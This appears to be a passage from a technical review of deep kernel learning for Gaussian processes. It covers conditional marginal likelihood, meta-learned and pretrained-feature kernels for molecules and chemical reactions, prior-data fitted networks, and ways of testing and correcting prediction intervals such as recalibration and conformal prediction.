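$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The last terms resemble a test of the finished model, because they predict an output from nearly all the others. The first terms show how well the prior predicts before it has seen much data, which matters little to someone who will condition on all the data anyway. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* therefore proposes the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first $m-1$ terms:

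$$\sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}) = \log p(y_m,\dots,y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}).$$

For example, suppose the function is an unknown constant with a prior mean of 0, the noise variance is 1, and ten measurements all equal 2. The model then predicts 1.82 with a prior variance of 1 and 2.00 with a prior variance of 100. The marginal likelihood is nevertheless 1.6 times higher with the smaller prior variance, because the larger one gives the first measurement a lower density. If that density is left out of the marginal likelihood, the result is 1.7 times higher with the larger prior variance.

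For a GP with Gaussian noise, the new objective needs no extra computation. The Cholesky factor already gives each term as $-\tfrac12 z_i^2 - \log L_{ii} - \tfrac12\log 2\pi$, so the sum simply starts at $m$. The value now depends on which points come first, so the paper also describes an order-independent version.

The paper compared the two objectives for deep kernels on UCI regression data, using training sets of different sizes. The conditional objective scored the model's predictions of the last 10% of the training points given the first 90%. It gave a lower test error and a better test likelihood when there were few training examples, but the gap closed as the number of examples grew. The conditional objective also helped Deep Kernel Transfer, which learns its kernel from other tasks, estimate the head angles of people outside the training data with less error. Wilson and colleagues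 cited the UCI result in 2025 when they recommended the conditional objective.

The paper attributes the gain to less underfitting. A prior sometimes has to spread its probability over many bad functions to include the good ones, and the marginal likelihood penalises this spread most noticeably when there is little data. The paper states that the conditional objective does not solve the separate problem of overfitting, because the optimiser still fits the hyperparameters to the outputs that the objective scores. With 50 training points and a 90% cut-off, the objective scores only about five outputs, and a neural-network mean function that fits them exactly can still drive the objective to infinity.

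The conditional objective was more robust than the marginal likelihood when the assumed noise was wrong. One test used too high a noise variance and varied one parameter of an ordinary kernel. The conditional objective still rose and fell with the test likelihood, but the marginal likelihood did not.

### An infinitely wide network as a guide

In *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*, Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya (2023) trained deep kernels with a similar predictive objective. They split the data at random, conditioned the deep kernel on one part, and scored its prediction of each output in the other part. On three small UCI data sets, the predictions were accurate but their error bars were too narrow.

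Their remedy adds a second GP as a guide, using the kernel of an infinitely wide network. Such a kernel has few hyperparameters to overfit, but it cannot learn features. At each training step, the program splits the data into new random parts $D_1$ and $D_2$ and conditions both models on $D_1$. Write $q$ for the deep kernel's posterior and $p$ for the guide's. The program then adjusts the deep kernel to reduce

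$$\frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{j\in D_2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(y_j\mid f_j)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(f_j\mid D_1)\,\|\,p(f_j\mid D_1)\big]\Big).$$

The first part rewards predictions close to the held-out outputs, and the second pulls the deep kernel towards the guide. Both have closed forms in regression. With the second part alone, the deep kernel would copy the guide, including its mistakes.

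With $\beta = 1$, the ideal $q$ at each held-out point is the guide's posterior after also conditioning on the output there. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1, the guide predicts 0 and the measurement is 1. If the guide's variance is 0.01, the target for the deep kernel is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the deep kernel should stay close to the guide's prediction and treat most of the difference between that prediction and the measurement as noise. If the guide's variance is 1, the target is 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.30.

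The objective pushes the deep kernel toward a standard deviation of 0.30 before it uses the measurement, even though the guide's standard deviation was 1. Under this objective, the ideal variance of $f$ at a held-out point never exceeds $\beta$ times the noise variance, however large the guide's variance is. This is too small wherever the deep kernel predicts no better than the guide, although a larger fitted noise variance could partly compensate.

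The method still improved greatly on ordinary DKL. Achituve and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on ten random splits of the Boston, Energy and Concrete data. Ordinary DKL had a log-likelihood of about −550 on Boston. The guided version was comparable to the best method in accuracy and log-likelihood on all three data sets. The guide on its own had a much larger error on Energy.

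Achituve and colleagues also trained on 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples from two regression data sets with many input variables, Buzz and CTSlice, and from the CIFAR-10 photographs. DKL overfitted strongly, and in some cases even its predicted values were much worse than the other methods'. Guided DKL matched or beat every competitor at every size. On CIFAR-10 it was the best calibrated method with 200 or more examples, and second only to the guide with fewer. They also tried DUE, which limits how much the network can distort distances, and often found it no different from ordinary DKL.

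The guide already worked well on Buzz and CTSlice, so someone with a small regression problem could reasonably use it without training a network. The case for combining it with a network is stronger on images, where the guide predicts less accurately.

### Fitting only the base kernel to the new task

When labelled data exist for related tasks, the network can learn from those instead. Deep Kernel Transfer learns every hyperparameter this way, including the noise variance and the length scale, and keeps them all fixed on the new task. Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, objected that tasks rarely share all of these. One laboratory's measurements may be noisier than another's. They thought related tasks were more likely to differ in noise or length scale than to need different features.

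Their method, ADKF-IFT (Adaptive Deep Kernel Fitting with Implicit Function Theorem), divides the hyperparameters accordingly. Call the network weights $\phi$ and the remaining hyperparameters $\theta$. Each past task has a support set $S$, which plays the role of the small training set, and a query set $Q$ of held-out points. The method fits $\theta$ to each support set by marginal likelihood and chooses one $\phi$ for all tasks:

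$$\theta^*(\phi,S) = \arg\max_\theta\, \log p(\mathbf{y}_S\mid X_S,\theta,\phi),$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\big[\log p(\mathbf{y}_Q\mid X_Q,S,\theta^*(\phi,S),\phi)\big].$$

The second objective is a conditional marginal likelihood averaged over tasks. It is evaluated on outputs from thousands of past data sets, and the network never trains on the new task's labels. Ordinary DKL is the special case in which $\theta$ includes every hyperparameter, and Deep Kernel Transfer corresponds to the case in which $\phi$ does.

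Training $\phi$ is harder than it looks, because every change to the network also changes the best $\theta$ for each task. Let $L_T$ be the negative of the first objective on one task, and $L_V$ the negative of the second. At $\theta^*$ the slope of $L_T$ in $\theta$ is zero. When $\phi$ moves a little, $\theta^*$ must move just enough to keep that slope at zero, and the implicit function theorem gives the distance. The full slope is

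$$\frac{dL_V}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial L_V}{\partial \phi} - \frac{\partial L_V}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_T}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_T}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}.$$

The matrix to invert has one row for each base-kernel hyperparameter, so it is tiny. The program also avoids storing every step of the search for $\theta^*$, which would need too much memory.

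The second term matters even in a simple case. If the network doubles all its features, the best length scale also doubles and the predictions stay the same, so the true slope in that direction is zero. The first term alone holds the length scale fixed and would usually give a nonzero slope, so training would waste effort rescaling features without changing the predictions.

### Results on molecules

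Chen and colleagues first tested ADKF-IFT on MoleculeNet, a collection of classification tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. They gave the model 20 labelled molecules and measured how often it ranked a random active molecule above a random inactive one. ADKF-IFT scored 82.4% on Tox21, 72.1% on ToxCast and 98.2% on MUV. The best competitor trained from scratch scored 82.1%, 69.7% and 66.5%. On SIDER, the smallest collection, ADKF-IFT scored only 67.7%, against 74.7% for the best such competitor. Chen and colleagues took the competitors' scores from an earlier paper and followed the same procedure, but the gain of 32 percentage points on MUV is so large that something besides the method may have differed.

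FS-Mol, the larger benchmark, has 4,938 training tasks and 157 test tasks, each associated with a protein. Chen and colleagues gave the models between 16 and 256 labelled molecules per test task. In classification, ADKF-IFT was significantly better than Deep Kernel Transfer, the next best method, at every size. In regression, the difference was significant with 64, 128 and 256 labels but not with 16 or 32. This may be because a few dozen noisy labels contain little information about the noise and the length scale, so values learned from other tasks work about as well as values fitted to those labels.

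Two further comparisons show where the gain came from. Fitting the base kernel to each new task did not improve the predictions of a network trained by Deep Kernel Transfer. Training with only the first term of the slope gave consistently worse results than training with both terms. Fitting the base kernel to the new task therefore helped only when the network's training had accounted for that fitting.

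Chen and colleagues then froze the networks trained on FS-Mol and used them on four molecular design problems outside that data set. They fitted a GP to each set of features using 32 or 64 labels and measured the negative log-likelihood on the remaining molecules (lower is better). "Fingerprint" is a hand-designed description of the molecule, and the "multi-task network" is an ordinary network trained to predict all the FS-Mol tasks at once.

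| Features | Docking | Antibiotics | Antivirals | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 1.138 | 1.669 | 4.601 | 1.091 |
| Multi-task network | 1.994 | 3.692 | 6.399 | 7.254 |
| Deep Kernel Transfer | 1.167 | 1.602 | 4.975 | 1.026 |
| ADKF-IFT | 1.137 | 1.496 | 4.781 | 0.996 |

ADKF-IFT produced the best learned features on all four problems. Compared with the fingerprint, which needs no training, they were clearly better on materials, tied on docking and worse on antivirals. The multi-task network's features did badly throughout, which suggests that features trained for accuracy can be a poor basis for a GP's error bars.

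Bayesian optimisation on the same problems found good molecules fastest with ADKF-IFT's features, except on the antiviral problem. There the multi-task network's features did better, despite having the worst log-likelihood.

### Frozen features from large pretrained models

A large pretrained model can replace the past tasks. If its weights stay frozen, only the GP's base kernel is left to fit, but even one hyperparameter can overfit a handful of labels. Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026) dealt with this problem in *GP-Adapter*, which applies GPs to features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They wanted to detect images from unfamiliar classes using only 1 to 16 examples of each familiar class. Each familiar class has its own GP for images, which is trained only on that class's examples, all with a target value of 1.

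Karvonen and Oates showed that the marginal likelihood favours an infinite length scale in the exceptional case where all targets are identical. Saito and colleagues reject any length scale with a log marginal likelihood above −5 and choose the remaining one with the highest likelihood. Since the likelihood tends to keep rising with the length scale here, the cap probably determines the choice more than the data do. With one or two images per class, every length scale gives a log marginal likelihood above −5, so the rule rejects them all and needs some other default.

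Regression targets usually differ from one another, so the danger is smaller. The larger concern with frozen features is that a general-purpose model may place two inputs close together for reasons unrelated to the output.

### GOLLuM

Ranković and Schwaller (2025), in *GOLLuM*, tested whether to fine-tune a language model through the marginal likelihood when only a few dozen labels are available. They used Bayesian optimisation to find high-yield chemical reactions. A template turns each reaction into text, the language model turns the text into a feature vector, and a GP with a constant mean and a Matérn kernel predicts the yield from that vector. Text can describe ingredients, temperatures and molecular structures in one format, so the chemist does not have to design a kernel for each.

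The simplest version freezes the language model and fits only the GP's length scale, two variances and constant mean. The other versions also train one or both of the following:

- a projection layer, which multiplies the frozen features by a learned matrix and applies a nonlinear function;
- low-rank adapters (LoRA), which change the language model itself by adding a product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices.

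A rank-4 adapter for a 768-by-768 matrix has 6,144 parameters, while the matrix itself has 589,824. The adapters and the projection still have many more parameters than there are labels. Ranković and Schwaller fit them together with the GP's hyperparameters by maximizing the exact marginal likelihood, using separate learning rates for the two groups. According to their published algorithm, training starts from scratch after every new measurement.

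Each search began with ten reactions drawn from the lower-yielding half and then chose 50 more, one at a time. The main test covered 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, a common way of joining nitrogen to carbon, divided among five products. The score was the share of the top 5% of reactions that the search found. For a product with an average number of reactions, that top group has about 40 members:

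| Features for the GP | Share of top 5% found | Approximate number out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 language model, frozen | 24.5% | 10 |
| Reaction fingerprint (DRFP) | 37.8% | 15 |
| T5 with adapters and projection | 42.6% | 17 |

Picking 50 reactions at random would find about 6%. Fine-tuning therefore greatly improved the language model's features, but searches with them found only about two more reactions each than searches with a fixed, hand-designed fingerprint.

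Ranković and Schwaller repeated the test on 19 chemistry problems, keeping the training settings they had tuned on one data set. Across these problems, the fine-tuned model found a 23% larger share of the top results than frozen features did. It came first on about half the problems and second on the others. Frozen features from a chemistry language model were better on two of the others, and molecular fingerprints were better at predicting solvation energy.

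The fine-tuning objective also seems to matter. An earlier method, LAPEFT, fine-tunes the language model on squared error, then estimates uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. A GP on frozen T5 features beat LAPEFT with the same language model on 85% of the problems. This comparison changes both the objective and the model that supplies the uncertainty, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.

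Training on the marginal likelihood moved reactions with similar yields closer together in feature space and the others further apart, as the gradient formula given earlier predicts. With at most 60 labels, a flexible network could also do this by memorising noise. That is less likely here because the searches improved and the learned features separated high-yield iodides from lower-yield chlorides, a distinction that makes chemical sense.

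Ranković and Schwaller acknowledge the earlier reports of overfitting in DKL and attribute their stable training to the separate learning rates. The pretrained starting point and the low-rank adapters may have helped as much. Ober and colleagues trained every weight of a small network from a random start, so their warning about overfitting still applies to networks trained that way.

The study also suggests comparing frozen features by the ratio of the fitted length scale to the average distance between points. Across 14 frozen representations, this ratio had a correlation of 0.92 with success in the search. The accuracy of the GP's predictions was less closely related to success. A relatively long length scale means that the output varies smoothly over the features, so each measurement gives information about more of the other candidates. But all 14 representations were compared on the same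 family of reactions, so the relationship may not hold elsewhere.

There is less evidence that the error bars are reliable. Ranković and Schwaller claim better calibration, citing predictive log densities from models trained on 60 reactions. More accurate predictions also improve those scores, which do not measure how many yields fell inside the 95% intervals.

### Networks that need no fitting

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) makes predictions for a new data set without being fitted to it. Researchers simulate a very large number of data sets from a chosen prior and train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the held-out outputs in each. The trained network takes the labelled examples and the new inputs together and returns a predictive distribution in one pass. TabPFN, the best-known example, was trained on synthetic tables and makes predictions for real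 ones.

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is trained to maximize the log score on held-out outputs, averaged over simulated data sets. The exact posterior prediction under the simulation prior has the best possible average score, so a perfectly trained PFN would reproduce it. If the simulated functions have different length scales and noise levels, that prediction averages over these hyperparameters instead of choosing one value of each. Simulation can also supply as many training tasks as needed. However, like any prior learned from simulations, a PFN inherits their errors.

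Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, mainly studied how PFNs represent frequency internally, but they also compared a small PFN with DKL on functions of one input. They trained a decoder that turns the PFN's internal activity into an ordinary kernel for an exact GP. The DKL baseline had 4,418 weights and biases, about 88 for each of its 50 training points, and was trained for 500 steps on the marginal likelihood.

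On functions drawn from a mixture of four spectral components, the PFN had a mean squared error of 0.00062, against 0.0011 for DKL and 0.0015 for the decoded kernel. A GP with the correct kernel family, fitted by marginal likelihood, had an error of 0.00019. On average, the PFN took 2 milliseconds per data set and DKL took 0.92 seconds.

Sharma and colleagues report log scores for the decoded kernel, given here as negative log densities, where lower is better:

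| True kernel | Decoded from the PFN | DKL | GP with the correct kernel family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | −2.64 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Periodic | −1.66 | −1.45 | −1.94 |
| Squared exponential × periodic | −1.53 | −1.52 | −2.86 |
| Two spectral components | −2.67 | −1.64 | −3.08 |
| Four spectral components | −2.27 | −1.63 | −3.00 |

The GP with the correct kernel family scored best in every row, so fitting a few hyperparameters to 50 points by marginal likelihood works very well when the kernel suits the function. Of the other two, the decoded kernel was clearly better in three rows and about equal when the true kernel was a product.

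DKL may have been underconfident here rather than overconfident. In the last row its predictions were more accurate than the decoded kernel's but its log score was worse, so its error bars must have been further from the right width. If both scores use the same scale and the error bars were all equally wide, a score of −1.63 means they were either about twice the right width or about 0.6 times it. DKL's score also varied very little between functions (standard deviation 0.06). Error bars that were too narrow would have produced some very bad scores on the harder functions, so ones that were too wide seem more likely. The fitted noise may not have had time to shrink in 500 training steps.

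The comparison favours the PFN, because it was trained beforehand on simulated functions much like most of the test functions, while DKL had no such training. On triangle waves, which were not in the simulations, the decoded kernel was only about as accurate as DKL with 50 or 100 training points.

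## Testing and correcting the intervals, 2018 to 2026

A user has to test a model's intervals against outputs the model has not used, because a high marginal likelihood does not show that the intervals are right. The user can then widen or narrow them to match those outputs.

### Leave-one-out errors

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each training output from all the others. Most models need $n$ separate fits for this, but a GP with fixed hyperparameters needs only the inverse of $C$. With $\boldsymbol\alpha = C^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m})$ as before, the prediction for output $i$ has mean and variance

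$$\mu_{-i} = y_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{(C^{-1})_{ii}}, \qquad \sigma_{-i}^2 = \frac{1}{(C^{-1})_{ii}},$$

where the variance includes the noise. *Routines for cross validation*, part of an R software package, computes the errors this way and cites Rasmussen and Williams's textbook. In the two-point example with outputs $(1, 0.8)$ and $r = 0.9$, $\alpha_2$ is −0.05 and the diagonal of $C^{-1}$ is 2.75. The prediction for the second output is therefore 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.60, the same as conditioning on the first output directly.

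The leave-one-out shortcut keeps the hyperparameters fitted to the full data set. R-universe's *Leave-one-out cross-validation and error correction* notes that this biases the result, because the omitted output influenced those hyperparameters. The bias is usually small with three or four hyperparameters and a hundred points. In a deep kernel, however, the omitted output also influenced where the network placed that point in feature space.

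In the earlier example of a zigzag network fitted to four noisy outputs, the leave-one-out errors are at most 0.35 and the stated standard deviation is 0.41, so all four outputs fall inside their 95% intervals. However, the interval at the first input would contain only 29% of new measurements.

For a fair check, the user has to retrain the network without each omitted point. Omitting a fifth or a tenth of the data at a time reduces this to five or ten training runs. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) gives closed-form formulas for omitting groups of points, but with a deep kernel these formulas still rely on a network trained on the omitted points unless it is retrained for each group.

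### Coverage by region

A cleaner test is to set some data aside before training and count how many of those outputs fall inside their intervals. The count should be split by region, or by distance to the nearest training point, since good overall coverage can hide poor coverage in one region. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight techniques on heart-rhythm and blood-pressure predictions and found that local checks gave practical information that global measures did not. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) plots interval width against distance to the nearest training point, which shows whether a model becomes less certain away from its data.

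For a deep kernel, the distance should be between raw inputs on comparable scales. Distance between features would hide feature collapse.

Small groups of test points can reveal only large errors in coverage. If 95% intervals are right and the outcomes are independent, 20 test points have only a 1.6% chance of producing four or more misses, so four misses are good evidence of overconfidence. But 18 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 68% to 99%. A random split also leaves few test points far from the training data, so holding out a whole region, such as the hottest tenth of the experiments, is a better test of extrapolation.

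### Recalibration

One way to correct intervals that fail the test is to measure how often outputs fall below each predicted quantile. Suppose only 80 of 100 calibration outputs fall below the model's 95% quantile. Kuleshov and colleagues relabel that quantile as the 80% quantile and use a higher one for 95%. They fit this correction at all levels with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the observed frequencies.

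They tested recalibration on eight UCI data sets with 194 to 8,192 examples. For a neural network with dropout, it reduced the calibration error on all eight, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on the Auto data set. For Bayesian linear regression, which is a GP with a linear kernel, it reduced the error on six and slightly increased it on two.

Kuleshov and colleagues fitted the correction to the training set and saw no significant overfitting, though they advise using separate data. With a deep kernel, separate data are essential because the network may have memorised the training outputs. Its errors on the training set would then be smaller than on new data, and the correction could narrow intervals that are already too narrow.

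This kind of recalibration applies the same correction everywhere, so it cannot widen the intervals in one region while narrowing them in another. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, allow the pattern of widths to change. They keep the first GP's predicted mean but compute the widths from a second set of hyperparameters $\theta$. For a quantile level $\delta$, the method works as follows:

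1. Compute the standard deviation $\sigma_\theta(x_i)$ at each calibration input.
2. Divide each calibration error $y_i - \mu(x_i)$ by it, and let $\beta$ be the $\delta$-quantile of the results.
3. Adjust $\theta$, mainly the length scales, to minimise $\sum_i \beta^2\sigma_\theta^2(x_i)$.

The predicted quantile is $\mu(x_*) + \beta\sigma_\theta(x_*)$. Capone and colleagues give a theorem that its true level is within $1/(N+1)$ of $\delta$, where $N$ is the number of calibration points. For $N = 99$, that is one percentage point. The usual proof of such a guarantee requires the pattern of widths to be fixed before the calibration outputs are seen, but the third step uses those outputs, so a further test on untouched data is sensible.

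They ran such tests on seven UCI data sets, using GPs with a squared-exponential kernel and 100 repetitions:

| Data set | 95% width, plain GP | Kuleshov's method | Capone's method | Calibration error, plain GP | Kuleshov's method | Capone's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |
| Yacht | 11 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.039 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 |
| MPG | 11 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 |
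| Wine | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.0058 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Concrete | 11 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.032 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Kin8nm | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.028 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Facebook | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The plain GPs look badly fitted. Their average negative log-likelihood on Boston was 1.6, while Ober and colleagues got 0.33 with the same type of model, though the two figures are comparable only if both papers scaled the outputs the same way. Much of the improvement over the plain GP may therefore come from a weak baseline.

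Capone's correction produced intervals between 1.8 and 3 times narrower than Kuleshov's, with almost the same calibration error. However, that error combines 21 levels, so it is weak evidence about the 95% intervals. On the Facebook data, Capone's method had a much worse negative log-likelihood than Kuleshov's (3.6 against −1.3), which suggests that some outcomes fell far outside the narrow intervals. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues more generally that shorter intervals are not always better.

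In a one-dimensional demonstration, Capone's intervals also widened less than the plain GP's as inputs moved away from the data. This keeps the intervals narrower when new inputs resemble the calibration inputs, but weakens the GP's main protection when they don't.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives finite-sample coverage without assuming that the GP is correct. The user trains the model on one part of the data and keeps $n$ calibration points apart. To build intervals that miss at most a share $a$ of outcomes:

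1. For each calibration point, compute the score $s_i = |y_i - \mu(x_i)|/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the predictive standard deviation.
2. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$-th smallest as the multiplier $q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, use the interval $\mu(x_*) \pm q\,\sigma_*$.

With 19 calibration points and 90% intervals, $q$ is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 3.0, the intervals are 1.8 times as wide as the usual Gaussian ones, which use 1.645 instead. For 95% intervals, $q$ is the 19th smallest score, which is the largest. With 18 points, the rule still requires the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the interval would be infinite.

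The guarantee requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it is no larger than $q$ with probability at least $1-a$. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that this argument does not require a correctly specified GP. The guarantee therefore also holds for an overfitted deep kernel, whose large errors on the calibration points would produce a large multiplier.

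The coverage probability is an average over new inputs, their outcomes and possible calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) stresses that when calibration points are few, the intervals from any one calibration set can have coverage well below this average. With 19 points and 90% intervals, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across calibration sets and an 8% chance of falling below 80%. To be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage, the user needs at least 22 points, even when using the largest score as the multiplier.

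When a model predicts several related outputs, separate intervals ignore the fact that their errors may cancel. Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, study GPs that predict the energies of and forces on groups of atoms. They replace the single-output score with

$$s = \sqrt{(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu)},$$

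where $\Sigma$ is the GP's predicted covariance of the outputs. If two energies each have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the energies has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The resulting elliptical sets preserve this, which matters because materials scientists often need energy differences.

### Shifted inputs

Under distribution shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. In the earlier example with a dense and a sparse region, total coverage was already 95% when 90% of inputs came from the dense region, so conformal prediction would barely change the intervals. Coverage would still fall to 83% if inputs were split evenly between the two regions.

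If only the distribution of inputs changes and the user knows how, weighting the scores restores the guarantee. Let $w(x)$ be the density of inputs in use divided by their density in the calibration data. The multiplier is now the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x_*)} \;\ge\; 1-a.$$

When all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) also covers calibration under a known shift of this kind.

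In the two-region example, the weights are 0.56 in the dense region and 5 in the sparse one. If the errors are Gaussian, weighting raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.24 and returns average coverage to 95%. It also makes the estimate of the multiplier noisier, because 1,000 calibration points with these weights carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. If a new input lies where the calibration data have zero density, its weight is infinite and its interval is infinitely wide.

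Users rarely know the density ratio and have to estimate it from unlabelled inputs, which makes the guarantee approximate. Weighting also cannot correct for a change in how the output depends on the input.

Searching for high outputs also causes a distribution shift, because the search tends to pick candidates whose outputs the model overestimates. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) uses a one-sided score, $(\mu(x)-y)/\sigma(x)$, to get a lower bound $\mu(x)-q\sigma(x)$ on a candidate's output. If the multiplier $q$ comes from typical calibration points, this bound can be too high for the candidates the search picks.

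### Coverage at a single input

Even with the right weights, the intervals in the example contain almost 100% of outcomes in the dense region and only 90% in the sparse one. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that coverage would hold at each input if the score had the same distribution at every input. Dividing the error by $\sigma$ meets this condition only if $\sigma$ is proportional to the typical size of the error and the error distribution has the same shape everywhere.

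Feature collapse violates that condition. In the earlier example, the collapsed kernel gave a distant input an interval of ±0.81 where ±2.06 was needed. The multiplier would have to be 2.5 times as large there, but this cannot be detected from calibration points close to the training data.

A user can instead compute a separate multiplier for each of several regions chosen in advance. This gives a guarantee within each region, but 95% intervals require at least 19 calibration points in each.

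### Saving data when there are few

Setting aside 20 of 50 measurements can make the predictions much worse. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) measured how splitting the data affected prediction error on a standard test function with six inputs. They chose the kernel's hyperparameters on one part of the data and used the other part for prediction and calibration. With 60 points in total, the root-mean-square error was 0.30 without a split and between 0.38 and 1.03 with one, depending on the proportions of the split.

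Two variants of conformal prediction use every data point both to fit the model and to calibrate its intervals. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (Pion and Vazquez, 2024) describes how each works for GPs. Full conformal prediction treats each possible output at the new input as if it were a measurement, and keeps the values whose leave-one-out score is not among the largest. Jackknife+ leaves out each training point in turn, predicts the output at the new input, and extends that prediction up and down by the omitted point's scaled error. It then takes suitable quantiles of the upper and lower ends to form the interval. For a nominal coverage of $1-a$, jackknife+ guarantees only $1-2a$, or 80% for a nominal 90% interval, but in practice its coverage is usually close to $1-a$. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024)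 introduced the GP version of jackknife+.

Both methods take little computation for a GP with fixed hyperparameters. But if the user chose the hyperparameters on the same data, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. In Pion and Vazquez's 2025 experiment, this lowered coverage on small data sets and made little difference beyond about 20 data points per input variable. Their kernel had one length scale per input variable and a few other parameters, so the result gives little reassurance about a network with thousands of weights. Using either method properly with a deep kernel would mean retraining the network many times. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) approximates that retraining for ordinary networks.

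### Coverage and width before and after

Pion and Vazquez also measured how full conformal prediction changed the intervals of ordinary GPs. They used noise-free test functions, a Matérn kernel and 20 training points per input, and averaged over 100 repetitions. They reused the training data to choose the hyperparameters, so the formal guarantee did not apply. These are the results for 95% intervals:

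| Test function | Inputs | Coverage before | Coverage after | Width after ÷ width before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 88% | 93% | 1.59 |
| Rosenbrock | 6 | 91% | 93% | 1.08 |
| Dixon–Price | 4 | 92% | 93% | 1.06 |
| Ackley | 4 | 93% | 93% | 0.99 |
| Hartmann | 3 | 95% | 94% | 0.99 |
| Branin | 2 | 100% | 96% | 0.60 |

The correction widened the intervals most where coverage was lowest, and narrowed them by 40% on Branin, where they had been too wide. Most of the other changes were small, because the plain GP was already close to the target.

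Pion and Vazquez's own method, BCR-GP, keeps the GP's mean and fits a distribution with adjustable tails to the scaled leave-one-out errors. It gives a smooth predictive distribution, which Bayesian optimisation can use more easily than a bare interval, but it has no distribution-free guarantee. In the version they judged a good balance between coverage and width, its 95% intervals contained 93% to 97% of outcomes. The reported widths are harder to interpret, because on Branin coverage fell from 100% to 97% even though the intervals became 1.91 times as wide on average, perhaps because a few repetitions produced extremely wide ones.

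Few studies appear to report results for deep kernels in regression both before and after correction. The closest evidence is from *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), which estimates the variance of an output from a trained network's internal features, without a GP. In its tests, conformal methods reached the stated coverage, while most networks that predicted both a mean and a variance did not. These figures are averages over all test points, so they don't show whether the intervals were wide enough on unfamiliar inputs. Lawal and colleagues found that conformal methods also lost coverage on such inputs.
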